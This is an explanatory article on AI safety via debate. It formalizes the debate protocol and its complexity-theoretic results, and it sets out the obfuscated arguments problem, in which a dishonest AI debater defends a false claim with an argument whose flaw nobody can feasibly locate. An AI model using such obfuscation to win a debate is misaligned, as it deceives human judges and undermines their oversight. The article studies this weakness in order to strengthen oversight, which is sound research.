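# Formal statements of the obfuscated arguments problem in AI debate

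## The debate game and the complexity terms it uses

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on tasks that are too large or difficult for a person to check directly. Two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, a human judge decides which won, and the developer trains both systems on the outcome. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate*. They observed that supervision gets harder in stages. People can demonstrate some tasks, and can judge others that they can't demonstrate, such as a robot's backflip. On harder tasks, a person would miss flaws in the answers. A second AI system could point out these flaws, but its criticism may also be flawed, and so may any criticism of that criticism. In a debate, the systems continue this exchange until a person can decide the point in dispute.

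*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software. One AI system submits a very large pull request (a set of proposed changes to a code base), and a second system reviews it. The reviewer claims that one function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The first system responds by tracing the function on that input, step by step. The reviewer disputes one line of the trace, a call to a library function, claiming that the library does not behave as the trace shows. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the production environment runs a different version from the documented one. A human can then look up the version and see who is right, without having read or understood the rest of the pull request.

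The human learns more about the whole pull request from judging that line if the reviewer chose it well. If the reviewer picked the weakest point in the code and still lost, the code is probably good. After a bad choice, the human knows little more than that the one line is fine.

In the general form of the zero-sum game that Irving and colleagues propose, two debaters see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge reads the exchange and names a winner. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question to be settled separately for each setting.

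### The protocol as a mathematical object

To prove results about the game, researchers translate it into complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. The question becomes a string $x$ of $n$ bits. A class of questions becomes a language $L$, which is a set of strings, and $x \in L$ means the correct answer to $x$ is "yes". For the pull request, $x$ would contain the existing code, the proposed changes and the specification, and $L$ would contain every such string in which the changes meet the specification.

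*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) models human judgement as an oracle $O$, a function that takes a question of fixed length and returns one bit, yes or no, in a single step. The oracle is a black box, so a program can query it but cannot look inside. Both the debaters and the judge may query $O$. In practice, a person answers the judge's queries, while a debater's query represents the AI system predicting what a person would answer, based on its training, so only the judge's queries take human time.

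A debate protocol is then a triple of programs $(A, B, V)$, all with access to $O$. $A$ and $B$ are the debaters and $V$ is the judge's procedure. The debate lasts $k$ rounds. In round $i$ each debater computes its next message from the question and everything that both have sent so far:

$$a^{(i)} = A^{O}(x, a^{(1)}, b^{(1)}, \ldots, a^{(i-1)}, b^{(i-1)}),$$

and likewise for $b^{(i)}$. (Debaters who take turns fit the same scheme, since either may send an empty message.) After the last round $V$ reads $x$ and all the messages, makes its queries to $O$, and outputs 1 if $A$ wins and 0 if $B$ wins. The human judge of the informal game has thus become two objects, with $V$ applying the rules and $O$ supplying the judgement. $V$ has to run in polynomial time, a notion explained below that stands for "feasible".

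Here $A$ argues that $x \in L$ and $B$ argues that it is not. A protocol decides $L$ if it meets two conditions, for some constants $c$ and $s$ with $1 \ge c > \frac{1}{2} > s \ge 0$:

- Completeness: if $x \in L$, the honest $A$ wins with probability at least $c$, whatever program the opponent runs in place of $B$.
- Soundness: if $x \notin L$, then whatever program the opponent runs in place of $A$, it wins with probability at most $s$ against the honest $B$.

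In both conditions, "honest" means following the prescribed strategy for the correct side. The opponent may use any strategy. With $c = 1$ and $s = 0$, the honest debater always wins. With a smaller gap, such as $c = \frac{2}{3}$ and $s = \frac{1}{3}$, the judge can run the debate several times and take the majority outcome, which widens the gap.

The definition also has a parameter for the running time of the honest debaters, and much of the later work depends on this parameter. Irving and colleagues put no limit on the running time. The 2023 definition by Brown-Cohen and colleagues sets an explicit limit, but still allows the dishonest side unlimited computation.

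Other versions of the definition differ in detail. In the 2026 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, $A$ first commits to a yes or no answer and then defends it. The judge's procedure assigns a payoff between $-1$ and $1$ instead of just declaring a winner. The soundness guarantee holds on average over questions drawn from some distribution, so it can fail on an individual question.

### Arguments as trees

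An argument for a claim forms a tree with the claim at its root. A debater splits the claim into $q$ subclaims, splits each of these into $q$ more, and continues for $d$ levels, until the oracle can settle each claim at the bottom with a single query. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) call this a decomposition tree of width $q$ and depth $d$.

For an example with width 3 and depth 2, suppose a software team counts a change as fit to merge exactly when three subclaims hold: the new function is correct, no other module breaks, and the change opens no security hole. If the specification allows three kinds of input, the first subclaim splits into three claims, that the function returns the right value on an empty file, on a file with distinct records, and on a file with duplicates. If the other two subclaims also split into three, the tree has $3^2 = 9$ leaves,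 and a person can check each on its own.

The aggregator is the rule that computes the truth of a claim from the truth of its subclaims. In this example it is AND, since all three subclaims have to hold. Li and colleagues have all parties agree on the aggregator before the debate starts, and they require it to give the right answer for a claim whenever it receives the right answers for the subclaims. It may also reject a split as too hard to verify, in which case the debater who proposed the split loses. Another natural aggregator is majority vote. For example, a claim in social science might count as true if most of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. A single false subclaim makes an AND false but can leave a majority vote unchanged. If 66 of 99 papers are correct and support the claim, there is still a majority without one of them, but if only 50 do, there is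 not.

A flaw in such a tree is either a false claim at a leaf or a step whose conclusion does not follow from its subclaims. With nine leaves, the judge can check everything. But a tree of width $q$ and depth $d$ has $q^d$ leaves, which is about 3.5 billion at width 3 and depth 20.

In debate, the debaters follow one path from the root to a leaf and write out only the splits along it, not the full tree. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Neither lists the beaches, the weather or the other destinations. If Alice abandons her line of argument and proposes Hawaii instead, she loses, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska.

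So following one path can replace checking the whole tree, if the debater choosing the path knows which branches lead to a false leaf. In a tree with one false leaf, a debater choosing at random would reach it one time in nine at depth 2 and one time in 3.5 billion at depth 20.

### Complexity classes

Complexity theorists group problems by the resources needed to solve them or to check a solution, measured against the length $n$ of the question. A program runs in polynomial time if its number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of $n$, such as $n^2$. A guest list can be alphabetized in polynomial time, since even a crude method that compares every guest with every other takes only about four times as long when the list doubles. With an exponential-time method, a single extra guest can double the work. Theorists treat polynomial time as feasible, which is generous because $n^{50}$ is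 also a polynomial, but it keeps the definitions simple.

NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a short proof, called a witness, that a polynomial-time program can check. One example is deciding whether two hundred wedding guests can be split among three rooms so that no two guests who have quarrelled share a room. Finding an arrangement may take a very long time, but checking a proposed one only requires going through the list of quarrels once.

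MA is NP with a checker that may toss coins and occasionally err. The letters stand for Merlin, who supplies the witness, and Arthur, who checks it. If the answer is "yes", some witness persuades Arthur with probability above $\frac{2}{3}$; if the answer is "no", every witness persuades him with probability below $\frac{1}{3}$. An auditor who receives a company's full ledger and adds up a few randomly chosen pages works this way, provided that any serious fraud would show on many pages.

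PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues give the example of perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. The board and the moves so far take up little memory, and a program can reuse the same memory to check each possible continuation, although it would not finish in any realistic time.

NEXP resembles NP, except that the witness may be exponentially long and the checker has exponential time to read it. For example, suppose a wedding has one guest for every possible fifty-letter name, and half a page of rules determines who has quarrelled with whom. The question of whether the seating can keep quarrelling guests apart fits on one sheet, but the witness is a seating plan with an entry for every name.

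Each class contains the ones before it. Most theorists believe that polynomial time and NP differ, but no one has proved it.

With computationally unlimited debaters, the original debate game reaches PSPACE. In *Writeup*, an account of work at OpenAI in late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues added cross-examination, which extends the reach to NEXP. Cross-examination lets a debater question a saved copy of its opponent that does not know how the debate has gone since the copy was saved. NP and MA are closer to everyday oversight, and they become $\mathrm{NP}^O$ and $\mathrm{MA}^O$ if the checker can also query human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that these are probably the most important classes for safety, because they cover the case where an AI system proposes a plan and supports it with a long argument that people could check with enough patience.

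All of these are classes of decision problems, which are questions with a yes-or-no answer. In a search problem, the task is to find an object. For example, deciding whether some arrangement of the guests keeps the peace is a decision problem, and finding such an arrangement is the matching search problem. A solver for the decision problem can often be used to solve the search problem. Here, one can ask whether a peaceful arrangement exists with the first guest in room 1, try other rooms until the answer is yes, fix that room, and repeat for each remaining guest.

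That trick works only if the right decision questions are easy. Fast primality tests can tell us whether a large number is composite, but finding one of its factors is a search problem with no known polynomial-time algorithm on ordinary computers. One could find a factor by repeatedly asking "is there a factor below $m$?", but nobody knows how to answer those questions quickly either. A debater can therefore be certain that something exists and still have no feasible way to find it.

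### The obfuscated arguments problem

An obfuscated argument supports a false claim and contains a flaw that both debaters know exists but neither can locate with the computation available to them. Suppose the AI system in the software example defends a false claim about its code with a tree of several billion leaves, exactly one of which is false. The reviewer is confident from long experience with similar code that the claim is false, so it knows the tree contains a flaw, but neither it nor the system that wrote the argument can tell where. Whichever leaf the reviewer attacks will almost certainly be correct, and the human will then award the win to the wrong side.

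Barnes and Christiano named the problem in *Debate update* (2020). They had been running debates with human debaters and judges, many of them about physics problems, and had repeatedly changed the rules to stop dishonest debaters from being evasive or exploiting ambiguous wording. Obfuscated arguments were the problem they could not fix. The best an honest debater could do against one was to say that each step had a small chance of being wrong, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is entirely correct.

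Barnes and Christiano wrote that Irving and others had raised the general difficulty several years earlier, warning that debate could fail because optimal play may be computationally intractable for the debaters. Irving and colleagues express a version of this concern in the 2018 paper, where they concede that no practical system will play optimally and that behaviour near the optimum is what counts. Barnes and Christiano presented as new their observation that people debating dishonestly in ordinary natural language could often create such intractable situations, and that the result was hard to tell apart from honest play. They took this as a sign that fairly general strategies for dishonest debaters might exist, rather than just a few odd cases.

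Li and colleagues describe the same asymmetry as a difference in computation, because identifying the flawed subproblem may take far more computation than creating the subproblems did. In the formal definition, this asymmetry threatens soundness. The honest $B$ has a winning strategy, since a debater with unlimited time could search the entire tree for the flaw, but no real system could carry it out.

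## Why debate reaches PSPACE when the debaters are unbounded

In the main theorem about debate, Irving and colleagues proved that for every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play, over polynomially many statements, gives the correct answer. Their model has no oracle. The judge is a polynomial-time program $H$ that outputs 1 if $A$ wins, and the debaters have unlimited computing time.

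The reach of the game grows with the number of statements. With no debate at all, $H$ answers the question itself, which covers only polynomial-time problems. If $A$ makes one statement $a$, then $A$ can win exactly when some $a$ gives $H(x, a) = 1$. That is NP, with $a$ as the witness. If $B$ may reply with a statement $b$, then $A$ can force a win exactly when

$$\exists a\;\forall b:\; H(x, a, b) = 1,$$

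where $\exists$ means "there exists" and $\forall$ means "for all". Suppose the question is whether some change of at most fifty lines would make a function return the right value on every input of up to a thousand characters. $A$ writes the change, $B$ writes an input, and the judge runs the changed function on it. The change alone would not convince a careful judge, who would still have an enormous number of inputs to try.

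Each further statement adds a quantifier. Any fixed number of statements corresponds to a level of the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of complexity classes that starts with P and NP. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the game reaches PSPACE.

### A three-variable debate

The standard way to write such a game is a quantified Boolean formula. It has variables that are each true (1) or false (0), a quantifier for every variable, and a condition built from "and" ($\land$), "or" ($\lor$) and "not" ($\lnot$). For example:

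$$\exists u\;\forall v\;\exists w:\quad (u \lor v)\land(v \lor w)\land(\lnot v \lor \lnot w).$$

$A$ claims that the formula is true and sets the "exists" variables, while $B$ disputes it and sets the "for all" variable. They move in the order of the quantifiers, so $A$ sets $u$, then $B$ sets $v$, then $A$ sets $w$. The judge puts the three values into the condition, and $A$ wins if it comes out true. There are eight possible debates:

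| $u$ | $v$ | $w$ | $u \lor v$ | $v \lor w$ | $\lnot v \lor \lnot w$ | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | false | false | true | $B$ |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | false | true | true | $B$ |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | true | true | true | $A$ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | true | true | false | $B$ |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | true | false | true | $B$ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | true | true | true | $A$ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | true | true | true | $A$ |
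| 1 | 1 | 1 | true | true | false | $B$ |

If $A$ opens with $u = 0$, $B$ replies $v = 0$ and wins whatever $A$ does next. If $A$ opens with $u = 1$, the first bracket is satisfied, and $A$ can satisfy the other two by setting $w$ to the opposite of $v$. So $A$ has a winning strategy, which means the formula is true. But a debater who defends this true claim will still lose to a good opponent after opening with $u = 0$.

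The order of the moves also matters. If the condition stays the same but the quantifiers become $\exists w\,\forall v\,\exists u$, $A$ has to set $w$ before seeing $v$. $B$ then sets $v$ to the same value, and either the second or the third bracket fails. The formula is therefore false, and $B$, now the honest debater, can win whatever $A$ does.

### Turning any PSPACE problem into a formula

For the remaining step, Irving and colleagues cite a textbook theorem that every PSPACE problem can take this form. The usual proof is itself a small debate. Suppose a program decides the problem using $S$ bits of memory, counting its current position in the code as part of the memory. It has at most $2^S$ different states, so if it ever accepts, it does so within $2^S$ steps. A longer run would have to repeat a state, and the program would loop forever. Write $R_k(c, c')$ for the claim that the program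 gets from state $c$ to state $c'$ in at most $2^k$ steps. Then

$$R_k(c, c') \iff \exists m\;\forall (s,t) \in \{(c,m),\,(m,c')\}:\; R_{k-1}(s,t).$$

$A$ names a state $m$ halfway through the run, and $B$ chooses which half to dispute. If the original claim is true, $A$ can name the real midpoint, and both halves are true. If it is false, at least one half is false for any $m$ that $A$ names, and $B$ can choose that half. After $S$ rounds, the dispute has shrunk to a single step of the program, which the judge checks. Each round takes about $S$ bits because $A$ must write out a full state, so the debate is about $S^2$ bits long. For example, a program with 1,000 bits of memory could run for $2^{1000}$ steps, but the debate about its answer takes roughly a million bits.

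Plain debate reaches no further than PSPACE. Barnes and colleagues point out that a backtracking search can solve any debate game with about as much memory as it takes to store the transcript. The search tries every possible statement but keeps only the current line of play in memory.

This mathematics predates AI debate. In *Alternation*, Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer (1981) defined a machine whose computation can branch in two ways. At an existential branch the machine accepts if at least one continuation accepts, and at a universal branch it accepts only if all of them do. To determine whether the machine accepts, one works backwards, as with the eight debates above, labelling each point of the computation with the "or" or the "and" of the points after it. They proved that such machines, running in polynomial time, decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. National Taiwan University's lecture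 notes *Alternating Turing machines* (2022) give the bounds in each direction. Simulating an alternating machine takes no more memory than the machine took time, while the halving argument lets an alternating machine simulate a memory-bounded one in time proportional to the square of its memory. Chandra and colleagues had already mentioned winning strategies in combinatorial games as an application. Irving and colleagues applied the theorem to training AI systems, using self-play (training a system against copies of itself) to approximate optimal play.

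### Where the proof needs unlimited computation

In the proof, the judge does little work and the statements are short, but choosing the statements takes a lot of computation. In the three-variable game, $A$ had to know that $u = 1$ wins before making the first move, and could find out by checking eight cases. With 100 variables there are about $10^{30}$ cases.

A cleverer method might avoid checking every case for some formulas, but probably not for all of them. Deciding whether a player has a winning strategy is PSPACE-complete, so a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in PSPACE. That holds even for quite simple games. The University of Oxford's lecture slides *Computational Complexity* (2022) give the example of Geography, in which two players take turns pushing a token along the arrows of a diagram. Each arrow can be used only once, and a player who cannot move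 loses.

There is also a short argument that no redesign of the rules can avoid this in general. Suppose the honest strategies for both sides ran in polynomial time. The judge could then run them against each other. If $x \in L$, the honest $A$ beats every opponent, including the honest $B$. If $x \notin L$, the honest $B$ beats the honest $A$. The judge could therefore answer the question in polynomial time without the debaters. Unless every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time solution, which almost no theorist believes, honest debaters must need more than polynomial time in some of these debates.

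The theorem therefore guarantees that a refutation of every false claim exists, but puts no useful limit on the computation needed to find it. In an example from Irving and colleagues, $A$ claims to know exactly how many primes there are among the numbers of up to $n$ bits. $A$ splits the range into two halves and states the count for each, $B$ picks a half whose count is wrong, and they repeat this until a single number remains. The judge only has to check that the counts add up and test one number for primality, which is easy. For numbers up to 20, $B$ can spot a false count by listing the eight primes. For numbers of up to 200 bits, the debate still takes only about 200 rounds, but the best counting algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite needs roughly $2^{n/2}$ steps, or about $10^{30}$. $A$ needs such counts to make an honest claim, and $B$ needs them to know which half to dispute.

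### How cross-examination reaches NEXP

The halving argument also requires $A$ to write down a complete state of the program. If the state is longer than the whole transcript, $A$ can only describe it loosely. Barnes and colleagues noticed that a dishonest $A$ can then wait to see which half $B$ disputes and interpret the midpoint in whichever way makes that half look correct.

Cross-examination takes away this freedom, as the enormous wedding from the previous section shows. $A$ claims that the guests can be seated in three rooms so that no two who have quarrelled share a room. With a guest for every fifty-letter name, the full seating plan would have more than $10^{70}$ entries, so $A$ cannot present it. Without cross-examination, if $B$ names two guests who have quarrelled and asks where they sit, $A$ can just say "room 1 and room 2", and could have made up a different answer for a different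 pair.

Now suppose that $B$ may question two copies of $A$, both saved before $B$ named anyone, and that each copy hears only one guest's name. A copy's answer can depend only on that name, so the answers copies would give for all possible names make up one fixed seating plan. If no peaceful plan exists, this one must put some quarrelling pair in the same room, and $B$ wins by asking about that pair. If the copies answer at random, $B$ can ask several of them about the same guest and show the judge the contradiction. An honest $A$ with a peaceful plan can answer all of these questions from that plan without losing.

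Barnes and colleagues make the corresponding argument for a long computation. The copies of $A$ answer questions about single bits of the state at any point in the run, so $B$ can treat $A$ as committed to the whole run and find a wrong step. If $A$ then changes one of the disputed bits to make the step look correct, $B$ asks a fresh copy about that bit and shows the inconsistency. The argument assumes that $B$ can predict the copies' answers, because both debaters are copies of the same system.

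It also relies on unbounded computation even more than before, because $B$ has to find one clash in a plan with more than $10^{70}$ entries. In their 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues limited the honest debaters to roughly the time it takes to check a witness, and had $A$ supply the witness. Their protocol with cross-examination then decided problems in $\mathrm{NP}^O$, a far smaller class than NEXP.

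Barnes and colleagues raised a separate doubt about training. A dishonest debater benefits from answers that its opponent can't predict but that agree with those of its own other copies, which reason exactly as the opponent does. They compared this to two teams of two playing rock-paper-scissors, where all four players are copies of each other and teammates lose if they make different moves. They suspected that the game has no equilibrium, in which case training might never converge, even though an honest debater has a winning strategy in theory.

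### How little the judge has to read

The judge's work can shrink much further. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures it by debate query complexity. For a yes-or-no function $f$ of an $n$-bit question, $\mathrm{DQC}(f)$ is the smallest number $\ell$ such that some debate always lets the honest side win while the judge reads at most $\ell$ bits of the question and transcript combined. The transcript can be any length.

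Their method starts from a circuit that computes $f$, meaning a network of simple logic gates whose wiring everyone knows. One debater writes down the output of every gate, and the other points to a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads the address of that gate, then its claimed output and its two inputs. For a circuit with $m$ gates this gives

$$\mathrm{DQC}(f) \le \log_2 m + 3.$$

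Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this step cross-examination too, but it involves no saved copies. For a PSPACE problem, the debaters first play the formula game. They then treat the judge's final calculation as the circuit, so the judge checks one gate instead of doing the whole calculation. Since that calculation takes polynomial time, $m$ is a polynomial in the question's length $n$, and the judge reads only $O(\log n)$ bits.

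The converse holds too, so the functions that a judge can decide by reading $O(\log n)$ bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a short advice string that depends only on the length of the question. A judge who reads $\ell$ bits, choosing each based on the earlier ones, can reach fewer than $2^\ell$ different positions. If the answer depends on every bit of the question, $\ell$ must therefore be at least about $\log_2 n$. Letting the judge toss coins and sometimes err lowers this minimum by at most about three bits.

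Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that the judge needs around 20 queries for a question of a million bits, however complex the problem. That figure is the minimum, because it leaves out the constant hidden in $O(\log n)$. Under their bound, the judge reads up to 43 bits if its calculation needs a circuit of $n^2$ gates, and up to 63 if it needs $n^3$. These numbers are still tiny, and all but three of the bits are the address of the gate.

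But the debaters now do nearly all of the work. In the $n^2$ case, after both have played the formula game perfectly, one writes down a trillion gate values and the other finds a wrong one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume all-powerful debaters, and they list as an open problem whether logarithmic reading survives when the debaters have limited computation. They also assume that everyone can inspect the judge's circuit, which nobody can do with human judgement. The result is therefore good evidence that the judge's reading time need not be the bottleneck, but it has no bearing on whether a real debater could find the faulty gate.

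### What the 2018 paper said about real debaters

Irving and colleagues described their complexity results as analogies and did not expect tractable machine learning to solve all of PSPACE. They took the theorem to mean that a system need not be limited by the human's ability to supervise it, and could instead be limited by the models' capacity and how well developers can train them. The gaps they listed in their theory include its assumptions that debaters have unlimited computational power and that judges make no errors.

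Irving and colleagues also discuss ways that limited debaters might fail. If one debater is much stronger than the other, it may be able to tell lies its opponent can't refute. They suggest using the same model for both sides, which removes the imbalance but leaves both debaters with the same limits. For simulations that involve chance, such as forecasting a chaotic system, they note that fixing the random numbers in advance keeps the problem within PSPACE, but that real systems probably couldn't learn the resulting protocol. They call their hope that nearly optimal debaters would still try to be honest "far from a solid argument".

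They also propose letting each debater see the other's internal activations, the numbers a neural network computes while producing its answer. They write that this would make an opponent's intentional lies "trivial to discover if not to refute", so they already recognized in 2018 that a debater might know a claim is false and still be unable to show the judge why.

The theorem was still encouraging because a trained system might have shortcuts. Barnes and Christiano later explained that they had never expected debaters to be unbounded. They had hoped that AI systems would develop compact representations of problems whose human-readable arguments are exponentially long, and that the debaters could expand only the disputed parts for the judge. By the end of 2020 they considered this too optimistic, because the representation that lets a system answer a question quickly may not help it find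 the error in an opponent's argument, since that argument can have a completely different structure.

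## A flaw that exists and a flaw that can be found

In a 2021 interview with AI safety podcast host Daniel Filan, Barnes described debate as one debater searching the other's argument tree for a flawed leaf. Simple logic guarantees that every argument for a false claim contains a flaw, but the search works only if the debater can also find it, which logic does not guarantee.

### Why a flaw must exist

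Suppose $A$ answers a question $x$ incorrectly. $A$ splits $x$ into subquestions $y_1, \ldots, y_q$ and answers them with $z_1, \ldots, z_q$. Let $L(y_i)$ be the correct answer to $y_i$, and let $M$ be the aggregator. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, $A$ loses at once unless $M$ turns $z_1, \ldots, z_q$ into $A$'s answer to $x$.

Now suppose every $z_i$ were correct. Since a valid aggregator turns correct answers into a correct answer, $M$ would have to produce both $A$'s answer to $x$ and the correct one, which is impossible because they differ. So the set of wrong answers,

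$$W = \{\, i : z_i \neq L(y_i) \,\},$$

has at least one member. The same reasoning applies to any subquestion in $W$, then to one of its own subquestions, and so on. After $d$ steps it reaches a leaf where $A$'s answer differs from the judge oracle's.

An informal debate has no agreed aggregator to guarantee that each step is valid, so the flaw may be an invalid step instead of a false leaf. The reasoning is otherwise nearly the same. Any wrong answer above the leaves has either another wrong answer or an invalid step directly below it, so a path of wrong answers from the root must end in a flaw within $d$ levels.

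An argument for a true claim can also contain a flaw. For example, a debater can defend good code with a bad reason, and a majority vote over papers can give the right answer even when several of the papers are wrong. Finding a false leaf therefore shows that the argument is flawed, but its conclusion may still be true.

The proof also gives no hint about which subquestions are in $W$. It only shows that they can't all have correct answers.

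### Locating the flaw as a search problem

Locating the flaw can be written as a search problem. The version below is a restatement in terms of decomposition trees, not a definition from the literature, and it assumes that every step is valid:

- Input: a question $x$, and a short program that produces any requested part of a decomposition tree for $x$ with the claimed answers. The claimed answer at the root is wrong.
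- Output: a path $(i_1, \ldots, i_d)$, with each $i_k$ between 1 and $q$, that leads from the root to a leaf with a wrong answer.

A solution always exists, by the argument above, and it is short and easy to check. The tree of width 3 and depth 20 from the first section has billions of leaves, but a path to any one of them takes only 32 bits to write down, and the judge can check that leaf with one query.

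The difference between existence and location comes down to the order of the quantifiers. Let $T$ stand for a tree with a wrong answer at the root, and let $\mathrm{Wrong}(T, \ell)$ mean that the answer at leaf $\ell$ of $T$ is wrong. The existence of flaws is the statement

$$\forall T\;\exists \ell:\; \mathrm{Wrong}(T, \ell).$$

A bounded debater needs something stronger, a single efficient algorithm $S$ that works on every such tree:

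$$\exists\,\text{efficient } S\;\forall T:\; \mathrm{Wrong}(T, S(T)).$$

Without the word "efficient" the two statements would be equivalent, since $S$ could look at every leaf.

Li, Li and Ren (2024), in *Metamathematics of Resolution Lower Bounds*, study a similar problem about mathematical proofs. The pigeonhole principle is the fact that if there are more pigeons than holes, two pigeons must share a hole. In 1985 Haken proved that resolution, a simple system of logical rules, needs exponentially long proofs of this fact. So anyone given a much shorter resolution proof of it knows, without reading the proof, that it contains an invalid step. Finding that step is a separate problem, and much of the paper studies how hard it is.

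Their paper also cites Buss's theorem that if a certain weak system of arithmetic can prove a statement of the form "for every $x$ there is a $y$", where $y$ is short and easy to check, then a polynomial-time algorithm can find $y$ from $x$. So a proof that a flaw exists can come with a method for finding it, if the proof uses only simple enough reasoning.

Theorists call a search problem total if every input has a solution. *Towards a Unified Complexity Theory of Total Functions* (Goldberg and Papadimitriou, 2018) describes the class TFNP, which contains the total search problems whose solutions are easy to check. The paper defines a problem in this class, Wrong Proof, that closely resembles the debater's task. A small circuit takes a line number and outputs that line of a purported proof, with the numbers of the earlier lines it supposedly follows from. The proof has $2^n$ lines, and two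 given lines contradict each other. Since the logical system is consistent, at least one line must contain an error, and the task is to find one. With $n = 40$, the proof has about a trillion lines, although each is easy to check.

A flaw can stay hidden from a debater only if the argument is too long for the debater to check in full. *Provable Reductions in TFNP* (2026) considers a version in which the program receives a logical formula, a proposed solution and a complete written proof that no solution exists. The solution and the proof can't both be right, so the program has to find either a condition that the solution breaks or an error in the proof. It can do this in polynomial time by checking the solution against every condition and reading every step of the proof.

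Theorists often show that a search is hard by proving it NP-complete, which means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Goldberg and Papadimitriou point out that no TFNP problem can be NP-complete unless "no" answers to NP problems always have short proofs too, which most theorists doubt. The evidence that flaws can be hard to find therefore has to come from specific problems that people believe are hard, such as factoring.

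Wrong Proof differs importantly from debate because anyone can see its two contradictory lines. A false claim in a debate may look just like a true one, so somebody first has to know that it is false.

### Four conditions to keep apart

Barnes and Christiano's description of an obfuscated argument involves four conditions:

- A flaw exists. This depends only on the argument.
- A debater knows that a flaw exists, because it has good reason to think the conclusion is false.
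- A debater can find the flaw with the computation it has.
- A debater can convince the judge that a flaw exists.

A debater who can find the flaw usually meets the other conditions too, because it can show the judge the false leaf. But a flaw can exist without anyone knowing, and a debater who knows there is one may be unable to find it or to convince anyone else that it exists. The table gives an example of each case.

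| Situation | Flaw exists | Debater knows it | Debater can find it | Debater can convince the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unnoticed error in a long mathematical proof | yes | no | no | no |
| A program fails a test, but nobody can trace the bug | yes | yes | no | yes |
| A reviewer has seen many similar programs fail, but has no failing test | yes | yes | no | no |
| A wrong line in a short execution trace | yes | yes | yes | yes |

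The third row is the dangerous one for debate because the reviewer is right but relies on an intuition built from many past cases that the judge hasn't seen. In the second row, an honest debater can still win without finding the bug if the rules let it present the failed test.

The 2024 post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives a formal model of a debater that knows about a flaw but can't find it. The model adds a second oracle to the human judgement oracle, for questions that the debaters can answer from their training. Either oracle may answer "I don't know". $A$ writes out a computation that consults the second oracle many times. If the real answer to every one of these queries is "I don't know", $A$ can write in a yes or a no for each, so that exactly one is wrong and neither debater knows which. $B$ then has to check every query and no longer saves work by following a single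 path.

### The factoring example

Barnes and Christiano illustrated the problem with a large number whose factors are unknown, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues turned the example into a recursive debate. For a small case, suppose $A$ claims that 91 is prime. If 91 had a factor other than 1 and itself, it would have one no larger than $\sqrt{91} \approx 9.5$. So $A$ can argue that 91 has no factor from 2 to 5 and none from 6 to 9. $B$ disputes the second interval, and $A$ splits it into 6–7 and 8–9. $B$ picks 6–7 and then 7, and the judge divides 91 by 7. With three correct choices, $B$ has found the only false leaf among eight.

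Now let $N$ be RSA-2048, a product of two primes with 617 decimal digits. $A$ claims that $N$ is prime, splits the possible factors into $q$ intervals, and claims that none contains a factor. The tree is easy to produce because $A$ only has to write down each interval's endpoints. If the intervals stop at $\sqrt{N}$, exactly one contains a factor. If they cover all the numbers below $N$, as in the version by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, at most two do.

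Both debaters can be sure that $A$ is wrong. By Fermat's little theorem, if $N$ is prime and $a$ is not a multiple of $N$, then $a^{N-1}$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by $N$. For 91 and $a = 2$ the remainder is 64, which proves that 91 isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors, 7 and 13. A few composite numbers pass this check for almost every choice of $a$. The stronger Miller-Rabin test avoids this problem. For any odd composite number, at least three quarters of the possible choices of $a$ prove it composite, and each attempt is fast even with 617 digits.

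Finding the right interval is hard, because an efficient method that always chose an interval containing a factor would let $B$ factor large numbers efficiently. With two intervals per level, $B$ could apply the method 1,024 times, halving the range each time, until the only number left was a factor of $N$. The security of RSA encryption depends on such factoring being infeasible. If $B$ chose intervals at random, it would succeed about once in $10^{308}$ debates.

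*Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) points out that a formal definition of factoring as a total search problem has to handle primes separately, since a prime has no nontrivial factor to find. In the debate about $N$, the Miller-Rabin test determines whether $N$ is prime before the search begins.

Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would be a real problem for debate, because the honest and dishonest arguments look so different. The honest debater can present a proof that the primality test works, and might persuade the judge that checking this proof is much easier than factoring. If nobody finds a mistake in the proof, that is good evidence that it is correct, whereas nobody would expect to find a factor of $N$ even though one exists. The rules could also ban arguments that rest on long lists of intervals. The honest debater can't find the flaw but can probably convince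 the judge that it exists, as with the failed test. Barnes and Christiano used the example as a simple illustration, and thought the judge would find it much harder to tell the two sides apart in practical cases.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores a way for $B$ to exploit the difficulty of factoring. $B$ multiplies two primes of its own and asks a fresh copy of $A$ whether the product has a factor in a given interval. $B$ knows the answer, so it can catch $A$ claiming knowledge that $A$ doesn't have. For this to work in general, $B$ must be able to create problems with a hidden solution that $A$ can't distinguish from the real ones. The post gives a counterexample based on proof of work, the kind of puzzle used in mining cryptocurrency. The solver has to find an input that a cryptographic hash function maps to a prescribed output. Even creating one such puzzle together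 with its solution is hard. The output must be fixed in advance, because otherwise $B$ could choose an input first and compute the output from it.

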